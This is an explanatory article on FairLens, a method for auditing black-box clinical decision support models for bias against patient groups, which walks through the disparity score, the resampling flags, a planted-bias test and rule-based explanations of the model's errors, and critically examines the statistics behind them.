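# FairLens: auditing black-box clinical decision support systems for bias

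## What FairLens is and what it audits

FairLens is a method for auditing medical prediction software without access to its inner workings. An auditor compares the software's predictions with a hospital's past records for each group of patients, then traces the errors in a badly served group to entries in those patients' histories. Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2021) introduced the method and tested it in detail on one model.

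The FairLens paper describes a hypothetical case in which a company offers a hospital a system that predicts which conditions a patient will have at the next visit. The hospital can run the system on any patient, but it cannot see the code, the weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or the training data. Before any doctor or nurse relies on the system, an auditor at the hospital wants to know whether it fails some patients more than others. The auditor has years of the hospital's own records, so they can give the system the early part of a patient's history and compare its prediction with what was recorded at the next visit.

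Hospitals are often in this position. According to the US government brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of the American hospitals that answered a 2024 survey used predictive AI inside their record systems, and 80% of those hospitals had models from their record system's vendor. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 74% checked at least some models for bias, but only 57% checked most or all of them.

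Cecilia Panigutti, then a doctoral student at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, wrote the FairLens paper with Alan Perotti, André Panisson and Paolo Bajardi of the ISI Foundation in Turin and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. It appeared in *Information Processing and Management* in June 2021. Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020) had posted a shorter preprint under the same title in November 2020, and the two versions differ in a few important places. Panigutti (2022) later reworked the study as chapter 6 of her doctoral thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*.

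FairLens addresses two questions about clinical systems that can be studied only by giving them inputs and reading their outputs. The first is how to find out whether a system does worse for some groups. The second is how to explain the particular mistakes it makes for those groups.

### The terms

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians predictions or suggestions about a patient. The term also has a legal use in the United States, where the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which such programs fall outside the rules for medical devices. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists the criteria. The software must, among other things, support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the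 professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. Such a review looks hard to provide for a model that nobody outside the company can inspect.

Such a model is a black box, meaning the auditor cannot see its code, weights or training data. FairLens requires only that the auditor can query the model at will, whether it runs on the hospital's machines or the hospital reaches it through an online interface.

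The records consist of codes from the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). Trained coders translate clinicians' notes into these codes, which hospitals use for billing and for sharing patients' histories. The codes are very fine-grained. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doctor AI* that pulmonary tuberculosis alone has 70 subcategories, although knowing that a patient probably has tuberculosis is enough to alert a doctor.

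Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) codes deal with this by grouping related diagnoses. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains the scheme, which groups over 13,600 ICD-9 diagnosis codes into clinically meaningful categories, over 260 of them according to AHRQ's *Central Distributor SID*. For instance, the single CCS category "Heart valve disorders" covers separate ICD-9 codes for different valves and defects. In the FairLens audit, the model takes ICD-9 codes as input and predicts CCS categories, so its predictions are less detailed than the patient histories it works from.

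The audit's ground truth is the set of diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded for a visit, so all its scores measure agreement with those codes. If a patient had a condition that the doctor missed or a coder left out, the audit counts a model's prediction of it as an error. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that the codes can misrepresent a patient's health because notes contain ambiguous abbreviations and some hospitals choose codes that pay better.

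### The model and the hospital in the main audit

No company supplied a real product to audit, so the FairLens paper simulates a hospital buying one. The hospital's records come from MIMIC-IV, a free database of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The release used covers 383,220 patients and 524,520 admissions between 2008 and 2019. The paper describes these as intensive-care patients, but the database is much broader. According to PhysioNet, which hosts it, the later version 3.0 contains 546,028 hospitalizations and only 94,458 intensive-care stays.

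The FairLens study includes only patients with at least two admissions coded in ICD-9, because a model that predicts the next visit from earlier ones needs at least two visits per patient. This left 43,697 patients and 164,411 admissions. Patients had 3.76 admissions on average, though one had 146, and each admission had an average of 11.22 codes.

Doctor AI, a neural network that Choi and colleagues had designed several years earlier, served as a stand-in for the commercial product. It processes a patient's visits in order. Each visit is represented as a long list of zeros and ones, with one place for every possible code. The network compresses that list and uses it to update a numerical summary of the patient. A final layer then uses the latest summary to compute a probability for each condition at the next visit. The original model also predicted medications and the time until the next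 visit, but FairLens used only the diagnoses.

The researchers trained Doctor AI on 29,714 of the patients, used another 5,244 for validation (checking the model during development), and kept the remaining 8,739, a fifth of the total, for the audit. The model was developed without these patients' data, as a fair test requires, but its training data came from the same hospital, with the same coders and the same mix of patients. A real vendor would probably have trained its system elsewhere, so the staged audit leaves out one of the most likely reasons a purchased system would fail, a mismatch between the vendor's patients and the hospital's own.

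### Overall accuracy

The auditor starts with how well the model does on everybody. The measure is recall@k, the share of recorded conditions that appear among the model's k most probable predictions:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{recorded conditions among the top } k \text{ predictions}}{\text{all recorded conditions}}$$

If a visit has eight recorded conditions and five are among the model's top ten predictions, recall@10 is 5/8, or 0.625. Choi and colleagues chose the measure because it resembles differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the most probable explanations and works from the list. They used values of k up to 30 to account for complicated patients.

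Doctor AI scored 0.481 at k = 10, 0.623 at k = 20 and 0.712 at k = 30 on the auditing data, so its top thirty predictions included about seven in ten recorded conditions. The published paper's results for the main audit include no comparison for judging these scores. Panigutti's thesis gives comparisons for the original Doctor AI data and for MIMIC-III, an older and smaller version of the Boston database. The "most frequent" rule in the table predicts the conditions that turned up most often in earlier visits.

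| Model and data | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor AI, MIMIC-IV auditing data | 0.481 | 0.623 | 0.712 |
| Doctor AI, original data | 0.643 | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| Doctor AI, MIMIC-III | 0.350 | 0.521 | 0.631 |
| "Most frequent" rule, original data | 0.566 | 0.674 | 0.717 |
| "Most frequent" rule, MIMIC-III | 0.383 | 0.473 | 0.491 |

On MIMIC-III, the crude rule beat the neural network at k = 10. The network had far more patients to learn from in MIMIC-IV, so the result may not hold there, but a hospital would want to know whether it does before paying for the network.

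In the preprint, Panigutti and colleagues treated the original Doctor AI figures as the performance "declared" by the manufacturer and compared them with the hospital's own. The published version omits the row of declared figures. The two sets of figures were never directly comparable, because the original data came from 263,706 primary-care patients in California who averaged almost 55 visits each, which gives a model much more information than three or four hospital stays. The preprint also describes a different split of the data, with 9,662 patients in the test set, yet its three recall figures for the auditing data match the published ones to the third decimal. One of the two descriptions is therefore probably not of the run that produced those figures.

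Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. With about 11 codes per admission, a recall of 0.712 means roughly eight correct entries in a list of thirty. An overall figure can also obscure much worse performance for one group, so the audit then divides the patients into groups.

### What counts as a group

The auditor picks some attributes and sets conditions on them, such as "aged 40 or under and insured through Medicaid". A group is then the set of all non-first visits of patients who meet the conditions. Panigutti and colleagues write it like this:

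$$G_k = \{\, v_{i,j} \mid j > 1,\; v_{i,j} \in p_i^{ch},\; p_i \in P,\; p_i^{att} \in c_k \,\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of all patients. Each patient $p_i$ has a clinical history $p_i^{ch}$, a sequence of visits, and a set of attributes $p_i^{att}$. The patient's $j$-th visit is $v_{i,j}$, and $c_k$ is the set of conditions that defines group $k$. The requirement $j > 1$ removes first visits, because the model has no history from which to predict them.

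The members of a group are therefore visits, and one patient can account for many of them. The group sizes in the paper show this, since the top size class reaches 24,446, nearly three times the number of patients in the auditing data. Patients who are often in hospital count more in the results than patients who came back once.

FairLens counts visits because patients' attributes can change between them. Patients age, and according to the MIMIC documentation, their recorded insurance and ethnicity may also differ between stays because staff record them afresh at each admission. Suppose a woman is admitted at 63 and 64 while on Medicaid, then at 66 while on Medicare. Her first visit gives no data point. The model predicts her second visit from the first, and the result goes into the group "female, 45–65, Medicaid". It predicts her third visit from the first two, and that result goes into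 "female, over 65, Medicare", even though she was on Medicaid at both earlier visits. Both results also count towards the broader group "female".

The preprint defined a group as a set of patients, so it is unclear where this woman belongs. The published formula mostly fixes this, but it still assigns attributes to the patient rather than to the visit. The definition works as the authors describe only if each attribute takes its value from the day of the visit.

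Groups can overlap, and a patient may fall into none if the auditor has chosen narrow conditions. The main audit uses gender, ethnicity, age (under 15, 15–25, 25–45, 45–65, and over 65) and insurance. Any of the four can be left unspecified, so two genders, five ethnic categories, five age brackets and three kinds of insurance allow 3 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 432 combinations, the number in the preprint. The published audit has 340, presumably because some combinations had too few visits to score.

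Insurance is included as a stand-in for income, which hospital records rarely contain. Medicaid is the American public programme for people with low incomes, so being on it gives some indication of a patient's means. The other two values are less informative. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, whatever they earn, and "other" covers everything else, which made up 47% of the preprint's auditing data. A gap between Medicare and Medicaid patients may well be a gap between old and young.

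Doctor AI receives only the codes and their order, not these attributes. Panigutti notes that removing sensitive attributes does not prevent discrimination, because other features correlate with them. A code for childbirth reveals a patient's sex, and a long list of chronic illnesses roughly indicates age. Because the model doesn't use the attributes, the auditor can also add any others the hospital holds, such as education or job status.

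### The six steps and the person who takes them

The audit begins with stratification, which sorts visits into groups. Scoring then gives each group a disparity score, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the ground truth, and ranking puts the worst-scoring groups at the top. The auditor chooses a group to inspect, either from the top of the list or for clinical reasons, and gets the three conditions the model over-predicts most and the three it under-predicts most. For one of those conditions, the explanation step uses a method called Doctor XAI to find which entries in each patient's history led to the error. The reporting step uses another method, GlocalX, to merge these explanations into a few general rules in ordinary language.

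Panigutti and colleagues intend FairLens for someone with a quantitative background who also knows healthcare well, such as the head of IT at a large hospital. That person would use the results to decide whether to adopt the audited system or correct its outputs first. In practice, hospitals often give this job to others. In the 2024 survey of American hospitals, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force as responsible for evaluating predictive AI, while 41% named IT staff, the group named least often.

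The authors did not design FairLens as an automated tool, and they say the auditor must judge whether a difference between groups is a real problem or has a legitimate medical basis. A group can score badly because the model has picked up a prejudice or because the group's members have more complicated illnesses, and the score looks the same in both cases. The authors had not yet tried FairLens with such auditors. They left to future work a test with a panel of experts to find out whether the intended users understand the output and make better decisions with it.

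## The disparity score: which patients the model serves badly

After sorting visits into groups, the auditor scores how badly the model does on each group. Panigutti and colleagues call this score disparity and define it as the "quantity that separates a group from a target standard" on some measure of performance, where the target is perfect prediction.

FairLens measures each group's disparity from perfect prediction, while studies of inequality often compare each group with a reference group. Suppose a model's recall is 0.70 for men and 0.60 for women. With men as the reference group, the disparity is 0.10 for women and zero for men. Measured from perfect prediction, it is 0.40 for women and 0.30 for men. With FairLens's method, the auditor doesn't have to decide whose care counts as normal, and a model that performs equally badly for every group still gets bad scores. But no model predicts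 perfectly, so every group has some disparity, and a single score is not evidence of unequal treatment.

A third option is to compare each group with the whole population. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, use a formula that covers several of these choices:

$$\epsilon_G = \mathbb{E}[M \mid G] - \theta$$

Here $M$ is the model's performance on one data point, $\mathbb{E}[M \mid G]$ is its average over group $G$, and $\theta$ is the target. Tang and colleagues usually set $\theta$ to the population average. For a measure such as recall, setting $\theta$ to a perfect score instead gives the FairLens version, apart from the sign.

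FairLens accepts any measure that can rank groups, including accuracy. The main audit uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares two whole distributions, because the model predicts many conditions at once.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. If the distributions are two piles of earth, the work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. In FairLens, the first pile is how often the model predicts each condition in a group, and the second is how often the hospital recorded each one:

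$$W(p,q) = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

The predicted distribution is $p$ and the recorded one is $q$. $T_{ij}$ is the share moved from condition $i$ to condition $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The plan $T$ must use up all of $p$ and produce exactly $q$.

Suppose a group has only three conditions, which make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the recorded diagnoses. The model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It has 0.1 too much of the first condition and 0.1 too little of the third, so the smallest move that corrects this shifts 0.1 from the first to the third. If all conditions are 1 apart, the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If they sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the first and third are 2 apart and the distance is 0.2, which doubles the score for the same predictions.

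Neither the published paper nor Panigutti's thesis states which distance between conditions the audit used, and the choice could change the ranking. In the CCS scheme, heart valve disorders have the number 96, essential hypertension 98 and falls 2603. If the distance were the gap between code numbers, predicting hypertension in place of a valve disorder would count as an error of 2, and predicting it in place of a fall would count as an error of 2,505. Groups with many injuries would then tend to look badly served. If all distances were equal, the two mistakes would count equally, although a doctor would probably consider the first closer to the truth.

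The plots in the thesis show raw scores between about 0.0004 and 0.0016. For Asian patients over 65, the predicted frequencies of the three most over-predicted conditions exceed the recorded ones by a total of 0.059. If the score compares those same frequencies, and all conditions are at least 1 apart, it has to be at least 0.059, over 35 times the top of the plotted range. The authors must therefore have rescaled the result or used much shorter distances. One guess is that they divided by the number of CCS categories, which would give figures of roughly the right size. Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores has to get the distance from the authors' code on GitHub.

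The published tables rescale the scores again, so that the worst group gets 1.00. A score of 0.88 therefore means that the group's score was 88% of the worst group's, not that the model was wrong 88% of the time.

### What disparity@30 misses

For each visit, Doctor AI outputs its 30 most probable conditions. Disparity@30 is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of these predictions and the distribution of recorded conditions, both pooled across all of a group's visits. The paper leaves it unclear whether all 30 predictions count equally or the more probable ones count for more. If they all count equally, a score of zero is practically impossible, because even a model that predicted all 11 of a patient's recorded conditions would make 19 wrong predictions.

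Pooling can also hide serious errors about individual patients. If three of ten patients have diabetes, the model could predict it for none of them and for three of the other seven. The predicted and recorded frequencies would both be three in ten, so diabetes would add nothing to the disparity score, even though recall for diabetes would be zero. If the model made the same kind of swap for every condition, the group would get a perfect score even though the model never correctly predicted a condition that a patient had.

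Recall has the opposite weakness, since it does not count false alarms, while the disparity score penalises conditions the model predicts too often. An auditor needs both measures for each group to find which patients the model serves badly, but the main audit ranks groups by disparity alone.

### The groups with the highest scores

Small groups can get high scores by chance. A group of 23 visits has around 250 recorded codes, spread over more than 260 possible categories, so its recorded frequencies are very rough. Panigutti's thesis includes an audit of a second model, CAML, which assigns ICD-9 codes to discharge notes. Among the high-scoring groups listed in that audit, scores fall as group size rises, from 1.00 for a group of 10 to 0.39 for 54 and 0.21 for 224.

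To allow for this, Panigutti and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples for each group size in the main audit, ignoring demographics, and scored each sample. This gave them the range of scores to expect from a random set of that size. They flagged a group if its score was above the range. They also divided the 340 groups into nine size bins and listed the highest-scoring group in each:

| Size bin | Highest-scoring group | Visits | Score |
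|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50 | Asian women aged 25–45 on Medicaid | 23 | 1.00 |
| 50–100 | Women over 65 on Medicare, "other" ethnicity | 70 | 0.84 |
| 100–200 | Women over 65, "other" ethnicity | 111 | 0.84 |
| 200–400 | Asian patients over 65 | 286 | 0.88 |
| 400–800 | Asian patients | 657 | 0.83 |
| 800–1,500 | White men over 65, "other" insurance | 1,082 | 0.86 |
| 1,500–3,000 | White men over 65 on Medicare | 2,783 | 0.86 |
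| 3,000–5,000 | White men over 65 | 3,894 | 0.86 |
| 5,000–24,446 | White patients over 65 on Medicare | 5,679 | 0.86 |

All nine groups were above the range. Seven consist of patients over 65, and FairLens concludes that the model seems to misdiagnose older patients often.

Rows in the table overlap, so it contains only about three separate findings, concerning Asian patients, older women of "other" ethnicity, and older white patients. White men over 65 made 3,894 visits, and all but 29 were by men in the Medicare or "other" insurance groups. The 70 visits in the second row are among the 111 in the third, and the group of all Asian patients includes those over 65. The finding about older white patients is the hardest to attribute to chance, because it is based on thousands of visits.

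In the preprint, Panigutti and colleagues ranked a very different group worst. They scored 432 groups without any resampling, and the worst was a group of 16, Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid. The second worst was a group of 34, Asian men aged 45 to 65 on Medicaid, with a score of 0.915. They wrote that the wide spread of scores among small groups would alert the auditor to possible fairness problems for rare patients. In the published version, they warn that this spread could occur by chance.

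The preprint also split the data and defined groups differently, so resampling isn't the only possible reason the ranking changed. Whatever the reason, a hospital acting on the first version would have started with 16 young Black men, and one acting on the second with a few young Asian women. Older patients stood out in both versions, which is another reason to take that finding more seriously.

### How many flags are due to chance

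The text of the published paper defines a flagged group as one whose score is above the 95th percentile of the random samples. At that threshold, about 17 of 340 groups would be flagged by chance if demographics made no difference. The plot's caption instead describes a band that contains 95% of the samples. If the band leaves out 2.5% at each end, eight or nine groups would be above it by chance. The paper doesn't report how many groups were above the line, so readers can't compare the actual number with the number expected by chance.

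The flags in the table are even weaker evidence, because the authors picked the highest-scoring group in each bin. The 340 groups fall into nine bins, or about 38 per bin. If those groups were independent, the highest would pass a 95th-percentile threshold by chance about 86% of the time. The groups overlap, which makes the true figure hard to calculate, but a flag on the top group in a bin is close to what an auditor should expect even from a model that works equally well for every group.

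Repeat visits probably make the number of chance flags higher than the simple calculation gives. Patients have about 2.8 scored visits each, so the 23 visits by young Asian women on Medicaid probably came from about eight women, while a random sample of 23 visits comes from nearly 23 people. One person's visits resemble each other, so real groups vary more than the random samples do, and the bands are too narrow. The auditor could reduce this problem by resampling whole patients, with all their visits, instead of single visits.

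*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) addresses the problem of testing many groups by resampling the audit data to bound the groups' disparities, with a guarantee that covers all the groups together. The method can also certify that a model performs adequately for a group, which a FairLens ranking can't do.

Tang and colleagues test whether each group's disparity exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. This matters for large groups, where even a trivial difference can be statistically clear. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It starts from each group's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the group had no excess disparity. With the groups sorted from the smallest p-value up, the procedure finds the last position $i$ at which

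$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{340} \times 0.05$$

and flags every group up to that position. The figure 0.05 is the tolerated share of false flags. FairLens would need more resampling to use this, because 1,000 samples can't measure a p-value much below 0.001. At least seven groups would have to reach that floor before the procedure flagged any. Tang and colleagues' own test also assumes independent data points and a measure that averages over them. A hospital could apply it to recall with one figure per patient, but not directly to a distance between pooled distributions.

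### When a real gap isn't the model's fault

Even if older patients really do get worse predictions, the model may be about as good as any model could be. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose health differs, and conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. Their proofs concern yes-or-no outcomes and measures that average over patients, so they apply more directly to recall for a single condition than to the disparity score.

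The argument is a particular problem for a score that compares the model with perfect prediction. An 80-year-old with six chronic illnesses may be much harder to predict than a 30-year-old who comes back to give birth, and a hospital can't hold the vendor responsible for that difference.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state what they think causes the difference and test it. In one of their cases, a given medical history carries the same risk in every group, but some histories are more common in one group than in another. To test for this, the auditor can give more weight to the younger patients whose histories resemble those of the older ones, and compare performance again. For a model that doesn't use group membership, such as Doctor AI, the difference should disappear. If it remains, the same history probably carries different risks in the two groups, and a model that used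 the patient's age might do better.

Even if the gap closed, Doctor AI might still handle long histories badly for patients of any age, and older patients would suffer most from that. But the hospital would know to ask the vendor about long histories rather than age.

Weighting doesn't help if the data contains a biased selection of patients. Pfohl and colleagues show that comparisons between groups can then be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. FairLens scores only patients who came back to the same hospital. People who went elsewhere or couldn't afford to return are missing, and the number missing may differ by age and insurance.

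### The planted-bias test

Panigutti and colleagues also tested whether the score detects a bias they had planted. They set aside a fifth of the data for auditing, removed 90% of the patients with "other" insurance from the rest, and trained one copy of Doctor AI on what remained. They trained a baseline copy on a random selection with the same demographic mix as the auditing data. The two training sets were the same size because a model with more training data would do better for that reason alone.

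Overall recall hardly differed between the two:

| Training data | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of "other" insurance removed | 0.449 | 0.586 | 0.671 |
| Baseline of equal size | 0.454 | 0.591 | 0.683 |

The disparity ranking changed more. The authors averaged the ranks of all groups with each kind of insurance, where a lower rank means a worse score:

| Insurance | Mean rank, baseline | Mean rank, biased model |
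|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 107.82 | 119.09 |
| Other | 111.24 | 93.97 |
| Medicaid | 143.75 | 155.04 |

The "other" insurance group moved from second place to first, as it should have, and its disparity@20 and disparity@30 clearly rose. Recall and micro-AUC barely changed in any insurance group. Micro-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a recorded condition above an unrecorded one, pooled over all visits.

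FairLens presents this as evidence that its score finds bias that standard measures miss. The result supports a narrower version of that claim. Doctor AI always lists 30 conditions, so similar recall means a similar number of wrong entries per list. The biased model therefore made about as many mistakes as the baseline for these patients, and the higher disparity probably came from a change in which conditions it got wrong. A hospital would want to know about such a change if the errors were now concentrated on a serious illness. Removing 90% of these patients' training data may have done them little harm.

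In the baseline, Medicare and "other" were only 3.42 places apart, so a small shift was enough to reverse them. The actual shift for "other" was 17 places, which is more convincing, but FairLens reports only one model of each kind. Without several retrained baselines, nobody can tell how far the mean ranks move when there is no planted bias. In the preprint, Medicaid patients seemed to fare worse than Medicare patients, but in this baseline Medicare has the worst mean rank and Medicaid the best.

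The planted bias also involved age, because removing patients with "other" insurance almost eliminated children under 15 from the training data. The biased model's worst group was white girls under 15 with "other" insurance, with 10 visits and a score of 1.00. All patients under 15 with "other" insurance came next among the listed groups, with 57 visits and a score of 0.66, and no group in a larger size bin scored above 0.42. The authors count this as detecting both an insurance bias and an age bias. But the test can't separate the two, and the highest scores may be mostly due to training the model on almost no children.

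These results also show why scores from different audits aren't comparable. Asian patients over 65 scored 0.88 in the main audit and 0.40 in this one, but the model's predictions for them may not have improved. The scale depends on the worst-served group, and the model did so badly on the children in this audit that every other group looked better by comparison.

An auditor at a real hospital would have a harder task, with no unbiased baseline to compare with the vendor's model. In the three largest size bins, the biased model's worst groups were all women over 65, and none was defined by "other" insurance. Someone who saw only the biased model's list of worst groups would notice the children but could easily overlook the adults with "other" insurance. The test also covers only one kind of bias, the under-representation of a group in training, at one very severe level. It checks only the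 ranking, so it provides no evidence on whether FairLens can correctly explain an error whose cause is known.

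## Explaining an error: from a flagged group to entries in the record

An auditor who has found a group the model serves badly still doesn't know which conditions it gets wrong. To identify them, FairLens computes a misdiagnosis score for each condition by taking the condition's relative frequency in the model's predictions for the group and subtracting its relative frequency in the group's records. The score is positive when the model predicts the condition too often and negative when the model predicts it too rarely.

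Panigutti and colleagues follow one case from start to finish. They picked Asian patients over 65, a group with 286 visits and one of the highest disparity scores. These conditions had the most extreme misdiagnosis scores:

| Most over-predicted | Score | Most under-predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unclassified" | 0.023 | Hepatitis | −0.009 |
| Essential hypertension | 0.020 | Other non-traumatic joint disorders | −0.008 |
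| History of mental health problems and substance abuse | 0.016 | Heart valve disorders | −0.007 |

The paper's example is the model's under-prediction of heart valve disorders in Asian patients. These disorders can be severe and may need surgery. The paper gives scores for only two other groups, and only for their most extreme conditions, so readers can't tell whether the model under-predicts valve disorders for Asian patients in particular or for everyone.

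Like the disparity score, the misdiagnosis score lets false alarms cancel out misses. The model missed a valve disorder 19 times in this group, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 286 visits had one on record, so 19 could be most of them or a small minority. The paper refers to 19 patients, but groups consist of visits, so some of the 19 may be the same person.

### Turning thirty predictions into one question

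Doctor AI lists 30 conditions for each visit, and the auditor wants to explain a mistake about one of them. For a chosen condition $\beta$, FairLens gives each visit $v$ a label:

$$l(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta \text{ is in the prediction or the record, but not both} \\ 0 & \text{if } \beta \text{ is in both or in neither} \end{cases}$$

A label of 1 means the model either missed this condition or raised a false alarm. In the heart valve case, FairLens explains only the 19 misses.

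In the preprint, Panigutti and colleagues labelled a visit 1 whenever the model predicted the condition, rightly or wrongly. The published label, which marks the model's errors, may change little in practice, though it looks like a big improvement. The explanation method tests the model on invented patients, who have no next visit on record, so no prediction about them can be wrong. The paper doesn't explain how it handles this. The obvious solution is to give each invented patient the real patient's outcome. For someone who did have a valve disorder, "the model was wrong" then means "the model didn't predict a valve disorder".

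The resulting rule therefore describes what made the model leave the condition off its list. It provides no evidence about what causes valve disease.

### How Doctor XAI finds a rule

Doctor XAI imitates the black box with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The tree only has to match the black box for patients who resemble the one in question. Panigutti describes the procedure in her thesis.

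First, the method finds the k real patients whose histories are most similar. Simply counting shared codes would make a broken hand as different from a broken wrist as from food poisoning, so Doctor XAI uses the ICD-9 hierarchy, in which specific diagnoses branch off from general ones. The similarity of two codes is

$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L) + d(c_2,L) + 2\,d(L,R)}$$

where $R$ is the top of the hierarchy, $L$ is the closest category that contains both codes, and $d$ counts the steps between two points. Two codes one step below a shared category that is itself three steps from the top have a similarity of 6/8, or 0.75. Codes that share only the top have a similarity of 0. The distance between two visits is the cheapest way to edit one list of codes into the other, where swapping similar codes costs less than adding or deleting one. A further algorithm then lines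 up the two patients' sequences of visits, which may differ in length.

Next, the method creates variants of these neighbours by masking medically related codes. It picks a code at random and deletes every code in the history with the same prefix. If it picks 276.4, a disorder of acid-base balance, it also deletes 276.1 and 276.2. One of the thesis's example patients has seven different codes, which would allow 128 combinations of deletions. Grouping them by prefix leaves three families and eight combinations, so the deletions remove whole conditions. Doctor XAI varies the neighbours instead of the patient because variants of a single patient might all get the same prediction, and a tree can't learn from identical predictions.

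The method then runs the black box on every variant and fits a decision tree to the outputs. The explanation is the real patient's path through the tree, written as a list of conditions such as "code 427.31 at or below 0.25".

Panigutti measured fidelity, the tree's agreement with the model on variants that she had kept out of its training. It is an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the two agree completely. She tested 1,000 patients from MIMIC-III and compared the full method with two alternatives that vary the histories by random statistical noise:

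| Use of medical knowledge | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find neighbours and create variants | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Only to find neighbours | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

At k = 10, medical knowledge helps a lot, but only if the method also uses it to create the variants. At k = 50, the advantage almost disappears. Each tree appears to have been tested on the same kind of variants it was trained on, so part of the gap may be because masked histories are easier to imitate. The test covered Doctor AI's ten most probable predictions, not its errors, and FairLens gives no fidelity figure for the 19 heart valve explanations.

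### How the rules encode time

A decision tree needs one number per code, but a history has several visits. Doctor XAI gives a code 0.5 if it appears at the last visit, 0.25 for the visit before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on, then adds these up:

| Visits at which the code appears | Value | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Last only | 0.5 | Yes |
| Second-to-last only | 0.25 | No |
| Second-to-last and third-to-last | 0.375 | Yes |
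| Third-to-last only | 0.125 | No |

A value "above 0.25" means that the patient had the condition at the last visit, or at the second-to-last visit and at least one before it. Panigutti and colleagues translate it as "in the last visit", but in their own example of the encoding, a condition has a value of 0.375 when the patient had it at the two earlier visits and not at the last one.

The mistake affects the main finding of the case. The most important rule requires the value for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to be at or below 0.25, but the final report describes this as "not diagnosed in the last visit". A patient with atrial fibrillation on record at the two visits before the last would fit that description but not the rule.

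Another condition in the rules is a value above 0.0005, which the report translates as "at least once in the latest three visits". But a code that appears only at the tenth-to-last visit also meets this condition, because its value is about 0.001.

### From 19 rules to three sentences

The 19 misses produced 19 rules with an average of ten conditions each. GlocalX merges similar rules step by step, trying to keep the set small while still reproducing the model's behaviour. It reduced them to five rules with an average of eight conditions. FairLens then picks the rule that covers the most patients, followed by the one that covers the most of those remaining, and translates the chosen rules into ordinary language. The final report for the heart valve case amounts to this:

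- The model missed 13 patients because they had no atrial fibrillation on record at the last visit.
- It missed 5 others because of an eleven-part rule. They had no aortic valve disorder at the last visit, but did have atrial fibrillation, an underactive thyroid, heart muscle disease, a rare lymphoma, a history of breast cancer, colon polyps, an angioplasty, a do-not-resuscitate order and side effects from two kinds of cancer drugs.
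- It missed the last one because of an aortic valve disorder, kidney disease with high blood pressure, and a raised count of one type of white blood cell.

Five of these patients probably didn't have everything in the second rule. They may be five visits by one very ill person. Or FairLens may count coverage loosely, since the paper defines a rule's coverage as the patients who "do not violate" it and doesn't specify how it treats codes a patient never had. Either way, an auditor can't do much with an eleven-part rule.

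The third rule is more worrying. Aortic valve disorders belong to the category the model failed to predict, so the model apparently missed a valve disorder in someone who already had one on record. The underlying rule has nine conditions, but the report gives only three.

### What the main rule explains

Atrial fibrillation often accompanies valve disease, so the model may well use it as a cue and miss valve disease in patients without it, which a hospital would want to know. But most people don't have atrial fibrillation, so the rule may fit most of the group's 286 visits, including many for which the model was right about valve disorders. FairLens builds its rules only from visits the model got wrong, and Panigutti and colleagues accept that the rules are valid only for those patients.

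The audit also doesn't show that the rule is related to being Asian or over 65. The model may miss valve disorders in white or younger patients for the same reason, in which case the rule would explain the error but not the disparity. To explain the disparity, an auditor could check whether Asian patients with valve disorders have atrial fibrillation on record less often than patients with valve disorders in other groups.

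Because the auditor can query the model at will, they could also test the rule directly by adding atrial fibrillation to the last visit of each of the 13 histories and running the model again. If it then predicted valve disorders, the rule would be much more credible. The paper leaves a related idea, explanations based on such altered histories, to future work.

The preprint's example shows why rules need checking. Panigutti and colleagues explained why the model over-predicted mood disorders in its worst-scoring group, which a table lists as Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid. The three main factors were suicidal thoughts, the absence of a rare spinal cord disease, and "outcome of delivery, single liveborn", a code that belongs on a mother's record. The text also calls the group male at first, but the later passage on the explanation refers only to "young black patients with Medicaid".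 The most likely reason is that they ran this step on a group that included women. The spinal disease is also a strange factor, because almost nobody has it, so its absence can hardly distinguish one patient from another. The published version omits the whole example.

### An audit of clinical notes

The explanation from Panigutti's audit of CAML, the model that assigns codes to discharge notes, is easier to check. The audit used 3,372 notes from MIMIC-III and focused on 224 notes on Medicare patients aged 45 to 65. CAML assigned these patients the code for congestive heart failure too often, with a misdiagnosis score of 0.005.

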